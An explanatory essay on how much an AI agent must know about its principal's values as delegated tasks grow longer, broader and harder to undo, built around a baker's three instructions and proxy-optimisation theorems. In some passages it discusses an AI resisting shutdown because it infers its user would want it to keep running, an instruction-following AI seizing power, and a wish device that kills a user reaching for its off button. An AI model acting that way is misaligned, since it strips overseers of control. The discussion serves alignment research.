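# How much an AI agent must know about a person's values as its tasks grow longer and more open-ended

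## What an agent must know about the person it acts for

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it act, such as by running code, sending messages, placing orders or moving money. Anyone who hands work to an agent also hands over some choices, and the agent can only make those choices well if it knows something about what the person wants. A few facts are enough for some tasks. The agent usually needs to know more as tasks get longer and instructions get vaguer, though researchers disagree about how much more.

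### Three instructions from one bakery

The owner of a small bakery might give an agent three instructions: order 200 kg of flour by Friday for no more than €250, grow her business this year, and manage her savings for the next ten years.

For the flour order, the agent has to choose a supplier, a grade of flour and a delivery slot, and perhaps decide whether to pay €15 more for a mill that has never delivered late. The main thing at stake is money, and the budget limits how much the agent can spend. A late delivery would lose the owner a morning's bread and a little of her customers' goodwill. The agent therefore needs only a few facts about her preferences (strong white flour, nothing delivered before five), and it could find most of them on last month's invoice.

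An agent told to "grow my business" must first decide whether to grow revenue, profit, customers or the number of shops, because each leads to a different plan. Opening on Sundays would bring in money but take away the baker's one free day. Borrowing against her house to fit out a second shop would put her home at risk. Frozen dough is cheaper but may hurt the bakery's reputation. Supplying a supermarket chain could mean starting at three in the morning instead of four, which would wear on her health. Some bakers would gladly make each of these choices, but the agent cannot tell from three words whether this baker would.

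The savings instruction gives the agent control of only an account, but the agent must still decide how much of the money to put at risk, how much to keep within reach in case an oven fails, and whether to pay off debt before investing. Those choices depend on what the money is for. Ten years of savings might pay for an earlier retirement, an operation without a waiting list or a second bakery, so the agent's choices also affect the owner's time and health. They could even affect her reputation, if the agent buys a fund that holds shares in a company her customers boycott.

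### Motive and knowledge

The person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts is its *principal*; here, the baker. An agent has *intent alignment* if it is trying to do what its principal wants it to do. This describes only the agent's motive. If the agent orders 200 kg of wholemeal flour because it mistakenly believes the baker wants wholemeal, it is still intent-aligned. A better-informed agent would have served her better without being any more aligned in this sense. An intent-aligned agent would also try to judge when to ask her, given how much the answer matters, how sure it already is and how annoying the interruption would be, but it could misjudge that too.

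*Value alignment* is a more demanding property. A value-aligned AI has goals of its own that match what is valued, so it could act well without instructions. The baker could leave such an agent in charge of the shop and say nothing, and it would notice both that the flour was running low and that she needed a holiday. People disagree about whether an open-ended instruction removes much of the difference between the two properties.

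An agent's *value knowledge* is what it knows about what its principal cares about, and how much. It is separate from motive, since a swindler may know his victim's hopes in detail and a devoted new assistant may know almost nothing. It is also separate from knowledge of the world, such as when the mill closes. Agents in use lack some of both kinds of knowledge. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) classifies the reasons why the company's coding agent, Claude Code, stopped work of its own accord. In 12% of the stops the agent needed missing credentials or access, and in 21% it needed test results or diagnostic information, which are facts about the world. In 35% it offered the user a choice between approaches, and in 13% it asked about a vague or incomplete request. Many of the stops in these last two groups, though surely not all, depend on what the user wants. The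 percentages are rough, since Anthropic used its own model to classify the stops, and they come from a product that people use overwhelmingly for software.

The "how much" in the definition of value knowledge does most of the work. Nearly every baker cares about money, sleep and a good name, so a list of those goods would fit nearly every baker and decide nothing between Sunday opening and a day off. For that the agent needs a *tradeoff rate*: how much of one good the principal would give up for a little more of another. If the owner would work one more hour this week for €30, and not for less, then her tradeoff rate between working time and money is €30 an hour. (Economists call this a marginal rate of substitution.)

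### What an extra hour is worth at 40 hours a week, and at 80

A person's tradeoff rate between two things depends on how much of each she already has. Suppose the baker works 40 hours a week and would work one more for €30. At 80 hours a week, another hour would take away sleep or her only dinner of the week with her children, and she might refuse to work it for less than €150. These figures are invented, but many people who have worked too much will recognize the pattern.

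An agent that knows only the first figure can handle many questions. If a wedding order would take two more hours next week and clear €100, the bakery should accept it, because at €30 an hour the owner's time costs her about €60. Suppose the same agent then considers a plan for a second shop, which would bring in an extra €2,000 a week and raise her hours from 40 to 80. At €30 an hour, the extra 40 hours would cost her €1,200, and the plan would leave her €800 a week better off. But her rate rises as her hours increase. If it rises in a straight line from €30 to €150, it averages €90, so the extra hours cost her €3,600 and the plan leaves her €1,600 a week worse off. The agent's mistake is to apply the €30 rate to hours for which it no longer holds, and it can make this mistake with correct arithmetic and no bad motive.

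The principal's *local preferences* are the rates at which she would trade one thing for another in the choices at hand, near her present situation. A *global value structure* is a ranking of all the outcomes she could reach, including ones far from her present situation, such as an 80-hour week, bankruptcy, fame, emigration, and every combination of these with every state of her health and family.

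To reject the second shop, the agent needed to know how her rate changes between 40 and 80 hours, which is far more than one number and far less than a ranking of every life open to her. The straight line is also a guess, since her rate might barely move until hour 60 and then rise sharply because her back gives out. The agent could instead propose a 45-hour week, see how she finds it, ask for her rate again and continue from there, using only local preferences at each step. That works as long as she is available to ask, can answer, and can go back to 40 hours if she hates it, which a signed lease on the second shop would prevent.

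### Horizon, breadth, stakes and reversibility

Four features of a delegated task seem to determine how much an agent must know about the person's values. They are easy to confuse because they often rise and fall together, so it helps to look at cases where only one is extreme.

*Horizon* here means how long an agent acts, or how far ahead its acts have effects, before the principal reviews them. Other writers use the word differently, so their figures do not measure horizon in this sense. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, defines a task's horizon as the number of sequential decisions or actions it requires. The research organisation METR publishes "time horizons" for AI models. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines these as the length of task, in working time for a human expert, at which METR predicts that an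 agent will succeed with a given probability, often 50%. This measures how hard a task the agent can manage, not how long it can run alone.

These meanings can give very different lengths for the same task. An agent might place a standing order for flour every month for ten years with nobody checking. METR does not count a thousand one-hour problems solved in a row as a thousand-hour task, and by the same reasoning the standing order is a few minutes' work done 120 times. Measured by the time until review, its horizon is ten years. But it affects little besides flour and money, each order is small, and one email cancels it. Because the task is so narrow, ten years of it require hardly more knowledge of the person's values than the first month did.

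In some cases, agents already work unattended for days. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude, the company's AI model, worked "largely autonomously" for 11 days to write a computer-checked proof of that theorem. Most turns are much shorter. In Anthropic's data up to early 2026, the median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, and only about one turn in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes, even at the January peak. But the amount of unattended work can also grow without any single agent running for longer. According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*, by June 2026 the heaviest 1% of daily users inside the company regularly generated more than 60 hours of agent work in a day, spread over many agents at once. No one can watch that much work in a day, so some of it must be reviewed later or not at all.

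*Breadth* is the number of different things the principal cares about that the agent can affect. Suppose the baker asks the agent to plan her Sunday off. The plan affects her sleep, friendships, children, knees and wallet. The stakes are low, because if the day goes badly, another Sunday comes in a week. The agent needs to know more *kinds* of things about her than the standing order required, but rough knowledge of each is enough.

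*Stakes* are how much the principal can gain or lose by a choice, and the sum that changes hands is a poor guide to them. If the baker sells her house for around €400,000, the agent puts at stake the difference between a good decision and a bad one, perhaps €30,000 between two offers or the cost of a sale that falls through. Those stakes are still high, even though the sale may take only a few weeks and mostly concerns money. An agent that slightly misjudges how much the owner would give up for a quick and certain sale could lose her more than the flour order could in a decade.

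The house sale also has low *reversibility*, the ease with which someone can undo an act's effects. A thirty-day right to cancel wouldn't change the gap between the two offers, but it would make a mistake much easier to undo if she noticed it in time. An act can also be hard to undo when little is at stake. A reply to a customer's complaint takes a minute and concerns one person's opinion of the bakery, but nobody can unsend it. Anthropic uses an email to a customer as its example of an irreversible action, and found that only 0.8% of nearly a million sampled agent actions appeared to be irreversible. That figure is only partly reassuring, because almost half of the actions were in software engineering, where keeping old versions is routine, and because a signed lease and a short email each count as one action.

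The baker's three instructions come out as follows.

| Instruction | Horizon | Breadth | Stakes | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order 200 kg of flour | Days | Money, a little goodwill | Small | High: she can return the flour or use it up |
| Grow the business this year | Up to a year | Money, health, reputation, risk, time | Possibly the bakery itself | Mixed: Sunday hours are easy to drop, a lease or a lost reputation is not |
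| Manage savings for ten years | Up to ten years | Money and risk directly, time and health through them | Much of her wealth | Mixed: the agent can sell a fund in a day but cannot undo a loss |

### Bounded tasks and open-ended mandates

The flour order is a *bounded task* because it has a test of completion (whether the flour is in the storeroom by Friday), a short list of things it may affect, and a limit on time and resources. "Grow my business" is an *open-ended mandate*, an instruction that gives a direction and leaves the means, limits and stopping point to the agent. The year will end, but no amount of growth will complete the instruction. Chen and colleagues define a task as a desired end state together with a checkable criterion of completion, and by that definition "Grow my business" is not a task. The savings instruction falls between the two. It has an end date, but "manage"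 is an activity, and the baker has not said what the account should look like after ten years.

A bounded task can be enormous. The Fermat proof ran to 13 million lines in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check each step of a proof, and the work could affect little beyond its own code. But Lean's check did not cover everything a principal might care about. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who has been formalising the theorem, noted in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that Claude's proof follows a 1995 account of the original argument, not the modern proof he is working on. Lean would accept either, so someone who wanted the modern proof would have had to ask for it.

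Much of the present evidence about what agents can do comes from bounded tasks. METR's test tasks are self-contained and well specified, with success criteria that a program can score, and METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes agents that carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People do the open-ended work of setting priorities and judging which results to pursue. But agents already receive broader instructions. In one of the most autonomous groups of actions that Anthropic found, agents traded cryptocurrency "for profit generation", though the company could not tell whether the trades were real.

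It is still unclear how much an agent must know about its principal's values to make choices she would accept, as its tasks grow longer, broader and higher in stakes and its actions become harder to undo. It is also unclear whether the agent ever needs to know her global value structure, or whether local preferences that it keeps up to date are enough, perhaps with a rough idea of where they stop holding. Argument, mathematics and finance theory bear on what an agent would need in principle, while experiments and long-term studies bear on whether people have settled tradeoffs for it to learn. Tests of agents, observations of agents at work, laws and AI developers' rules show what agents do with the knowledge they have and how far others let them act on it.

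## Whether an open-ended goal turns following intent into learning values

A short argument seems to show that an instruction like "grow my business" leaves no real difference between following the baker's intent and learning everything she values:

1. An open-ended goal forces the agent to trade some things the principal cares about against others.
2. To settle a tradeoff, the agent needs a rate.
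3. The right rate depends on everything else the principal has.
4. So the agent needs her global value structure.

If all four steps hold, even a devoted agent would have to learn how the baker ranks every life she could lead before it could serve her well, and intent alignment would collapse into value alignment. Most of the writing relevant to this collapse argument is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The writers were often thinking about humanity's future, but their disagreements apply fairly well to smaller tasks.

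### Knowing what she wants, and acting on it

The four steps are about what an agent must know, while value alignment is about its goals. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano deliberately left knowledge out of his 2018 definition of intent alignment.

Wei Dai, a persistent critic of Christiano's proposals, objected that the definition obscures crucial problems. It makes helping people understand their own values, and defending those values against manipulation by other AIs, questions of competence, which sounds less pressing. Christiano agreed that he should not have used a definition to suggest which problems were urgent, though he still wanted to study the problems separately. Dai's complaint is fair for anyone about to delegate, since the second shop costs the baker €1,600 a week whether her agent is indifferent or only ignorant. But the difference affects how she can fix the problem,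 because an ignorant agent that is trying to help will use whatever she tells it, while an indifferent one may not.

An agent can also know a great deal about a person's values without having the goal of acting on them. In *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* (2024), Seth Herd argues for building AI that follows instructions. He imagines an employee who is quite certain that the boss, deep down, wants a vacation. A good employee still asks before arranging a month's cover, because the boss would probably dislike having someone else make that decision. This employee has some of the knowledge that the collapse argument requires, but waits for permission. So if the argument works, it shows that an agent needs as much knowledge to follow intent *well* as to act on values directly, even though building an agent to do one would remain different from building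 it to do the other.

### Tradeoffs in a task as limited as painting cars

Growing a bakery forces tradeoffs. A few improvements, such as repairing an oven door that leaks heat, sacrifice nothing the owner cares about, but an agent that keeps looking for growth will run out of them. Limiting the task may not eliminate tradeoffs.

In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes a *genie*, which carries out a command and then waits for the next, from a *sovereign*, which acts on its own in pursuit of long-term goals. Eliezer Yudkowsky, another early writer on AI risk, calls the genie a *task-directed AGI*. He thinks people should first list the problems of building a sovereign and then see which ones a limited task makes easier, because anyone who starts from limited tasks may overlook some problems. According to *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, a list of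 research problems on the reference website Arbital, the agent can accomplish such a task once and for all, in a limited space and time and with limited effort, and can ask the user about ambiguities before and during the work.

Those limits are harder to write down than they look. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the Disney cartoon in which Mickey Mouse orders a broomstick to fill a cauldron. Suppose the broomstick's goal scores 1 if the cauldron is full by one o'clock and 0 if it isn't. Although this goal seems to have a natural end, a broomstick that maximises its *expected* score will keep pouring until the workshop floods, because its senses might be wrong and another bucket always makes it slightly more likely that the cauldron is full. An agent with the flour order could similarly buy from three mills in case two of them fail. A stopping rule fixes this. The broomstick could accept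 any plan that has at least a 95% chance of filling the cauldron at least 90% full, carry it out, and stop. But someone still has to choose the 95%. Even for flour, the most bounded of the baker's three tasks, the right figure depends on a tradeoff rate, namely how much she minds a morning without bread compared with paying for spare sacks.

Arbital's own example is an AGI that someone can safely ask to paint every car on Earth pink. It must not run over people standing between it and the cars, or choose a poisonous paint because it is cheaper. Choosing the paint also involves a tradeoff, between price and health. Yudkowsky takes this point to its extreme in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, which describes an imaginary device that resets time until events match a specification. The device has a button for users who regret their wish, but it avoids futures in which anyone presses the button.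 When one user reaches for the button, a burning beam kills him before he can press it. For such a device, Yudkowsky concludes, "No wish is safe." If the same were true of agents, an agent would need to know the baker's global value structure even to order flour, and it would hardly matter whether a goal was open-ended.

But the device has no information about its user beyond the specification. A human assistant, or an AI model trained on a large amount of human writing, starts with the knowledge that people dislike poison and falling beams, which covers nearly every way a flour order could go badly wrong. It doesn't cover whether this particular baker would give up her Sundays. So limiting the task mostly removes the need for knowledge specific to the principal. The agent still needs general knowledge of what people value, but it can get that from other sources.

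### When a rough bound or a rule will do

An agent can often settle a tradeoff without knowing a precise rate. The wedding order would make a €100 profit for two hours' work, so the agent should accept it if the baker values her time at less than €50 an hour, and it only needs to know whether she does. Many business decisions are lopsided enough for a rough guess to settle them, but close ones need a more precise estimate.

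An agent can also follow a rule instead of learning how much a person values each thing. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) proposes aligning AI systems with the standards appropriate to their social role, such as general-purpose assistant, instead of with anyone's preferences. The people affected by those standards would negotiate and agree on them. Human professions already work partly like this. An accountant who would never pledge a client's house without her signature doesn't have to find out how much she loves the house. The paper also criticises expected utility theory as a standard for either humans or AI. Under that theory, a rational agent ranks its options by a single measure of value, weighted by probability. If people needn't have such a ranking, an agent can hardly be at fault for not finding it. Experiments on people's choices bear on whether they do have one.

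However, role standards give less guidance on an open-ended mandate than they give the accountant. They rule out the worst choices but leave many acceptable ones. Using frozen dough, opening on Sundays and signing a supermarket contract would all comply with any plausible code of conduct for business managers, so the agent would still have to decide which of them to do.

### Two extra hours, ten, and forty

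The baker's price for an hour of her time surely depends on her savings, her debts, her children's ages and the state of her back. When a change is small, an agent doesn't need to know how these interact, because her current price already reflects them. If she would work one more hour for €30, she has taken her debts into account, and the agent can use the €30 without knowing that it would be €20 if she owed more. This holds as long as her debts stay roughly the same.

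In the invented example above, her rate rises in a straight line from €30 at 40 hours a week to €150 at 80, or €3 for each extra hour. Working *h* extra hours therefore costs her 30*h* + 1.5*h*² euros. An agent that sticks to €30 an hour leaves out the second term, which grows with the square of the extra hours.

| Extra hours a week | Cost at a fixed €30 | Cost at the rising rate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
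| 2 | €60 | €66 | €6 |
| 10 | €300 | €450 | €150 |
| 40 | €1,200 | €3,600 | €2,400 |

Multiplying the extra hours by twenty makes the error 400 times as large. Whether the error changes the decision depends on the pay. The second shop would bring in €50 for each extra hour, so at a fixed rate of €30 the agent would accept any amount of such work. At her rising rate, the baker gains 20*h* − 1.5*h*² euros, which is positive only up to about 13 extra hours. At that pay, the fixed rate therefore leads to the wrong decision only for jobs longer than that. To find the limit, the agent also needs to know how fast her rate is rising, and even a rough value would have been enough to reject the second shop.

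Christiano similarly distinguished two kinds of value learning in Arbital's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*. *Narrow* value learning picks up the subgoals a person is already pursuing, such as booking an appointment for Tuesday without putting anyone out or fixing a bug without causing new ones. *Ambitious* value learning aims to learn her preferences over very long-term outcomes, so that the AI could carry on with her goals if she died tomorrow. While she was alive, it might pursue quite different subgoals from hers over months and years if it judged that they served her better. Christiano thought the ambitious version very hard. People give inconsistent answers even to simple questions about how to balance their own welfare with other people's, and he doubted that a unified "what I want" exists in many such cases. He also saw why someone might think the ambitious version necessary,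 since a clever enough machine will make long-term plans that no human would have thought of, and people will want to use them.

Such plans are also a problem because people have not yet developed criteria for judging situations they have never faced, as *What is narrow value learning?* points out. Dai worries that even well-meaning AIs could give people so much power, or put them in such unfamiliar circumstances, so fast that their values would no longer lead to sensible judgments. Christiano accepted that this was a real problem but preferred to treat it as a separate one. A baker who has never employed anyone may have no view yet on how much profit she would give up to avoid dismissing a friend. So the collapse argument is strongest for a large move, since the old rates no longer apply, but that is also where the agent may find least to learn.

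Taking small steps doesn't always help either. *Humans are not agents* gives the example of a person who prefers not to live past a hundred but who, in every year of life, wants to live until the next. An agent that followed her wish each year would defeat her long-term preference without ever misreading her. The baker could likewise agree each January to wait one more year before hiring a manager, while sincerely meaning to have dinner with her children before they leave home. Small prediction errors can also add up. Suppose the baker would raise some concern in only one decision out of a hundred. The best guess for any single decision is that she wouldn't raise it, so an agent that always relies on its best guess may never raise it at all.

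### What she would want if she had longer to think

Even when a mandate takes the baker far from her present life, the agent does not need to know her whole ranking if she can make the judgments as they come up. Much of Christiano's defence of narrow learning depends on this. He argued that people with good assistants might form and carry out very sophisticated plans themselves, so help with their short-term goals would be enough. An AI might also learn her preferences well enough to help her deliberate with fewer mistakes, then treat as valuable whatever she concluded was valuable. And it could use all its ingenuity to pursue aims that are useful whatever she finally wants, such as acquiring resources, understanding the world better and keeping her in effective control of the AI.

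That last idea suits the savings account better than the shop. Money in a fund can grow without any work from her, and she can decide later what it is for. Growing the bakery takes up some of her mornings, so to gather the resources, the agent has to use some of the goods whose rates are in doubt.

Christiano later described the target as a person's *short-term preferences on reflection*, meaning what she would want to happen in the near term if she had a long time to think about it. In his example, which is close to the baker's instruction, the person wants the AI to make her money and to make sure she stays in control of the company and its profits. Dai objected that the notion's scope kept changing. Christiano used examples as narrow as the Tuesday appointment to argue that such an AI would be safe, but examples as broad as acquiring flexible influence to argue that it could compete with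 less restrained AIs. Christiano answered that the narrow learner was meant as a step in training, and that the finished system would learn from something much more capable.

Another participant in the discussion asked whether an AI with this target would serve people candy, since on reflection they like the taste and refuse it only for longer-term reasons. Christiano replied that he meant people's preferences about the near future, which depend partly on what comes later. This answers the objection, but it requires the agent to know something about people's long-term values. To predict whether the baker, after long thought, would sign a lease this month, the agent must predict how she would weigh the years that follow. It still has less to learn than a full ranking, because only the steps actually available to her matter.

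Following intent also comes closer to learning values when intent includes what a user would want on reflection, largely regardless of how long the task is. Dai pointed out that an AI might conclude, rightly or wrongly, that its user would on reflection want it to keep running, and so resist her actual attempt to switch it off. Christiano said that serving reflective preferences differs from accepting correction, and that designers might want to enforce acceptance of correction anyway, for robustness. The meaning of "what she wants" seems to matter at least as much here as whether the goal is open-ended. An agent that follows what she would want after ideal reflection could overrule her even about flour, while one that follows what she says and intends now can grow her business for a year and still be following her.

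### Instructions, and knowing when to check

Herd would give the AI a different goal. It would learn what people tend to mean by what they say, and its central aim would be to do what they have told it and will tell it. It would check with them before doing anything consequential. People wouldn't have to settle in advance what they want for the far future, because they could work it out as they went. In *Machines of Faithful Obedience* (2025), the computer scientist Boaz Barak similarly believes it is possible to build AIs that "follow the words and intent of our instructions" and report faithfully on what they do and observe, though he offers this as a premise and does not defend it. Faithful reporting matters a good deal because a principal who judges one step at a time learns about most steps from the agent's account.

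Herd's examples show how much value knowledge such an agent would still need. An employee told to raise sales of one model doesn't do it by taking customers from another, because the boss might not want that. An employee told to create a European division brings back possible plans before committing to one, because each would open some opportunities and close others. Neither employee knows how much of one thing the boss would trade for another, but they know that the boss cares about the other model and about future opportunities, and that the boss's answer could change the plan. So an agent that has only a list of the things the baker cares about can recognize that it ought to ask, even though the list settles no tradeoffs.

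Herd admits that an AI taking its goal to an extreme might seize power so it could carry out every future command, and that the aim of following future commands conflicts with shutting down on request. He thinks people could find and fix serious faults like these if AI improves slowly, but much less easily if it improves fast.

An agent may not be able to tell which actions it should check with its user. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, told Dai he thought a well-motivated AI would easily realise that it should avoid irreversible, high-impact actions until it understood people's values better. Dai asked how the AI could recognise such actions beforehand, since what counts as high-impact or even reversible depends on what people value. An agent that throws out a bakery's old sourdough starter can buy another for a few euros, but if the baker inherited the old one from her grandmother,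 the agent has destroyed something it cannot replace. Arbital's list includes the opposite hope, that "big impact" will be simpler to define than "bad impact", so that an agent could check every big impact with its user.

Dai allowed that caution would work if the AI were only slightly unsure of people's values, because it could then avoid anything that would be drastic under any likely version of them. An AI's uncertainty about an ordinary baker's values probably falls somewhere in between. Almost any version of those values would include the house, the lease and the owner's health. An agent could check on all of these while knowing rather little about her, but it would miss the sourdough starter.

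### How often a mandate goes that far

How often real mandates go beyond the range where local rates are good enough depends on facts that argument alone cannot settle: how sharply people's rates change, how large a step the agent takes before anyone reviews it, and how many of its choices are close enough for the error to matter. "Grow my business" might lead to a better website and a new price list in one bakery, and to a second shop and a bank loan in another. Competition could also lead agents to take larger steps under the same mandate over time. Dai saw a basic tension between respecting a user's short-term preferences and succeeding in the long run against AIs that don't stop to do so. A baker whose rival's agent never waits for an answer may feel pressure to give her own agent more room.

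Testing an agent on small choices would not settle the question either. In the discussion beneath Arbital's list, one side proposes that an AI can learn most of the difficult parts of a limited task from people's judgments of its plans, and suggests that how hard each would be is an empirical question. The other side worries that a system could do perfectly on a test with the same kind of problems it had trained on, while the assumption that mattered went untested until the stakes were real. If an agent has priced bread and scheduled deliveries to the baker's satisfaction for a year, she has good evidence about its next delivery schedule but much weaker evidence about how it would handle a lease.

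## Mathematical results on longer horizons and broader goals

An agent working for the baker will get some of her tradeoff rates a little wrong. How much she loses as a result depends on how long the agent keeps using the wrong rates, whether it has overlooked anything she cares about, and how far it moves her from where she started. Simple models can separate these effects if we assume for now that she puts a definite value on every outcome.

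### A small error, repeated for ten years

Suppose an agent compares plans that each last *H* weeks, and its estimate of what a week is worth to the baker is never wrong by more than *e*. Its estimate for a whole plan is then wrong by at most *eH*. If A is the plan that would really serve her best, and B is the plan that looks best to the agent, then

true value of B ≥ estimate of B − *eH* ≥ estimate of A − *eH* ≥ true value of A − 2*eH*.

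The middle step holds because the agent preferred B. So the baker loses at most 2*eH* by following the agent's choice, and she loses that much only if the agent overrates B and underrates A by the full *e* every week.

If *e* is €20, the most she can lose is €2,080 over one year and €20,800 over ten. To guarantee that she loses less than *d*, the agent needs *e* below *d*/(2*H*). If a baker won't risk losing more than €1,000 in total, the agent's weekly estimates must be accurate to within about €9.60 for a one-year plan and about €0.96 for a ten-year plan.

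This implies that longer tasks need more exact knowledge of a person's values only if *d* stays the same as the task grows. If a week of running the bakery is worth about €1,000 to her, a loss of €40 a week is 4% of the total after one year and still 4% after ten. Few people who hire a manager for a decade expect his mistakes over the whole decade to cost no more than those in the first year.

The bound is also a worst case. If the weekly errors were independent and averaged zero, they would partly cancel, and the typical total error would be only about three times as large over ten years as over one. But errors about a person's values probably don't cancel this way, because an agent that underrates the baker's free Sunday by €20 will underrate it every Sunday until somebody corrects it.

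Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove a version of the bound for an agent that discounts the future. With a discount factor γ, each period counts γ times as much as the one before, so all future periods together count as much as 1/(1−γ) full periods. A discount factor of 0.99 therefore gives an effective horizon of 100 periods. If the agent discounts at the right rate, it loses at most 2/(1−γ) times its largest error about the value of a period. This is the bound 2*eH* with 1/(1−γ) in place of *H*.

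Both versions need a single *e* that covers every outcome the agent might bring about. For the standing flour order, the same small *e* is enough for ten years, but in a growing business, more time makes new outcomes possible. If the agent prices the baker's time at a fixed €30 an hour, it misjudges two extra hours a week by €6. That error costs her at most €6,240 over ten years, while the second shop, with its 80-hour week, costs her €6,400 in four weeks. An agent with only a week to act could hardly have got her to an 80-hour week. The length of a task alone seems to matter less than the unfamiliar outcomes an agent can reach with more time.

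### Leaving something off the list

To have any *e*, the agent must put some value on everything the baker cares about. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) ask what happens when an agent's goal leaves some of those things out.

In the model, a human cares about *L* attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so raising one attribute leaves less for the others. Each attribute has a minimum value. The human has to act through a robot, and she gives it a *proxy*, a goal that includes only some of the *L* attributes. The robot changes the world step by step to raise its score on the proxy, and continues until the score is as high as it can get.

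They prove in their first theorem that if the robot's changes settle down to a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its minimum in that state. If free time were missing from the proxy and still above its minimum, the robot could remove a little of it, use the freed resources to raise profit, and get a better score, so the state would not be final. The robot reduces free time only because doing so lets it raise profit.

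Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call this unsurprising and point out that the final state may not be bad. If the minimum is eight hours' sleep and two days off a week, reaching it does the baker little harm. Their second theorem gives conditions under which the result is bad. Roughly, suppose that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and that some omitted attribute can fall far enough. Then optimising *any* incomplete proxy eventually pushes the human's utility below any given level. The first condition tends to hold when people value each extra unit of a good less than the one before, or when each extra unit is harder to get.

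Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their model with a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. The first two are easier to measure, so the designers put only those in the proxy. Total utility rises at first, levels off and then falls quickly. In their model, total utility also eventually falls for every other pair of attributes the designers might have picked.

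### Ninety units of profit, free time and reputation

A smaller example shows the size of the effect. Suppose the baker has 90 units of resources to divide among profit *p*, free time *f* and reputation *r*, with at least 1 unit for each, and the true value to her of a split is ln *p* + ln *f* + ln *r*. Because of the logarithms, an extra unit of any good is worth more to her when she has less of it. Going from 1 unit of free time to 2 is worth as much to her as going from 30 to 60.

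| What the agent maximises | Profit | Free time | Reputation | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her true value | 30 | 30 | 30 | 10.20 |
| All three, with profit weighted double | 45 | 22.5 | 22.5 | 10.03 |
| Profit and reputation, omitting free time | 44.5 | 1 | 44.5 | 7.59 |
| Profit alone | 88 | 1 | 1 | 4.48 |

Doubling the weight on profit leaves her only 0.17 worse off, while forgetting free time leaves her 2.61 worse off, about fifteen times as much. An agent that remembered all three goods would have to give profit roughly sixteen times its proper weight before it did as badly as the agent that forgot free time. Knowing which things a person values can therefore matter more than knowing their exact weights.

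The damage also depends on how far the forgotten good can fall. Suppose the baker forbids the agent to reduce her free time below 20 units. An agent that cares only about profit and reputation will then split the remaining 70 units between them. The result is worth 10.11, slightly more than she gets from the agent with the doubled weight. She can therefore set a limit instead of specifying a tradeoff rate, as long as she remembers to set it.

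### How far a crude goal can go

Profit alone comes last in the table, but it isn't always a bad goal. Suppose the baker is short of money and starts with 20 units of profit, 35 of free time and 35 of reputation, a combination worth 10.11. She tells her agent to raise profit, and it does so by taking equally from her free time and reputation.

| Profit | Free time and reputation, each | True value |
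|---|---|---|
| 20 | 35 | 10.11 |
| 30 | 30 | 10.20 |
| 41.3 | 24.4 | 10.11 |
| 60 | 15 | 9.51 |
| 88 | 1 | 4.48 |

The agent pursues the same goal throughout, but it helps the baker only until profit reaches 30, then starts to undo those gains. Once profit passes about 41, she is worse off than she would have been without the agent. "Grow my business" may still be a sensible instruction for a baker in this position, provided she checks on the agent before it goes too far.

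Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a general form of this. They define the *sensitivity* of an attribute as the utility that a small increase adds, divided by the room the increase takes up. In the 90-unit example, the sensitivity of profit is 1/*p*, or 0.05 at the start, compared with about 0.029 for each of the other two. Their theorem assumes that the human builds the proxy from the attributes with the highest sensitivities, and that the robot is *efficient*, meaning it gives up an omitted attribute only to gain more of a mentioned one. Under these assumptions, every change that raises the proxy within some region around the starting point also raises the human's true utility. The size of this region depends on how quickly the sensitivities change, so the theorem doesn't give a single figure for it.

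Efficiency matters because a robot without it might wreck the bakery's reputation for a few cents of extra profit, so the human's only safe move is to switch such a robot off at once.

If the robot is efficient, the human can update the proxy at regular intervals and accumulate many small improvements, provided the robot doesn't change the world too much between updates. Another remedy is to have the robot keep every unmentioned attribute exactly as it is, so that any gain in the proxy is a gain for the human. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell admit that this is hard to do when there are many unmentioned attributes and nobody has listed them.

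The two remedies work better together than either does alone. At each step, the human names the most and least sensitive attributes, and the robot trades between those two while leaving everything else fixed. If utility and resources both have diminishing returns and no sudden jumps, this process ends at the best possible state. From (20, 35, 35), the robot might first trade free time for profit to reach (27.5, 27.5, 35), then trade reputation for profit to reach (31.25, 27.5, 31.25), a state whose value is within 0.01 of the best possible.

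In this model, an agent with an open-ended goal doesn't need to learn the baker's global value structure. It finds the best split by using her tradeoff rates between two goods at a time, near her current situation. But she must know at every step which good she is shortest of, and the agent must be able to leave the rest of her life alone.

### Agents that care about everything on the list

An agent's goal can also be poor even when it includes every attribute the human values. *Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) examines when maximising a proxy does harm. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) report in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* that Neth found the omitted-attribute result insightful but thought it covered too few kinds of proxy, since a proxy may respond to every attribute and still be simpler than what the human values.

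Cross and colleagues studied this case. They define a *tradeoff proxy* as a goal that rises with every attribute the human cares about but may trade them off at the wrong rates. The *Pareto frontier* is the set of states in which nobody can raise one attribute without lowering another. Their main result about tradeoff proxies is that, if the possible amount of each attribute is limited, then for every state on the frontier, some tradeoff proxy ranks that state above all others. In their example, a restaurant's agent has accurate figures for the number of meals served and for customer satisfaction, and its goal rises with both. Some such goals would still lead it to serve as many meals as it can and give up satisfaction completely.

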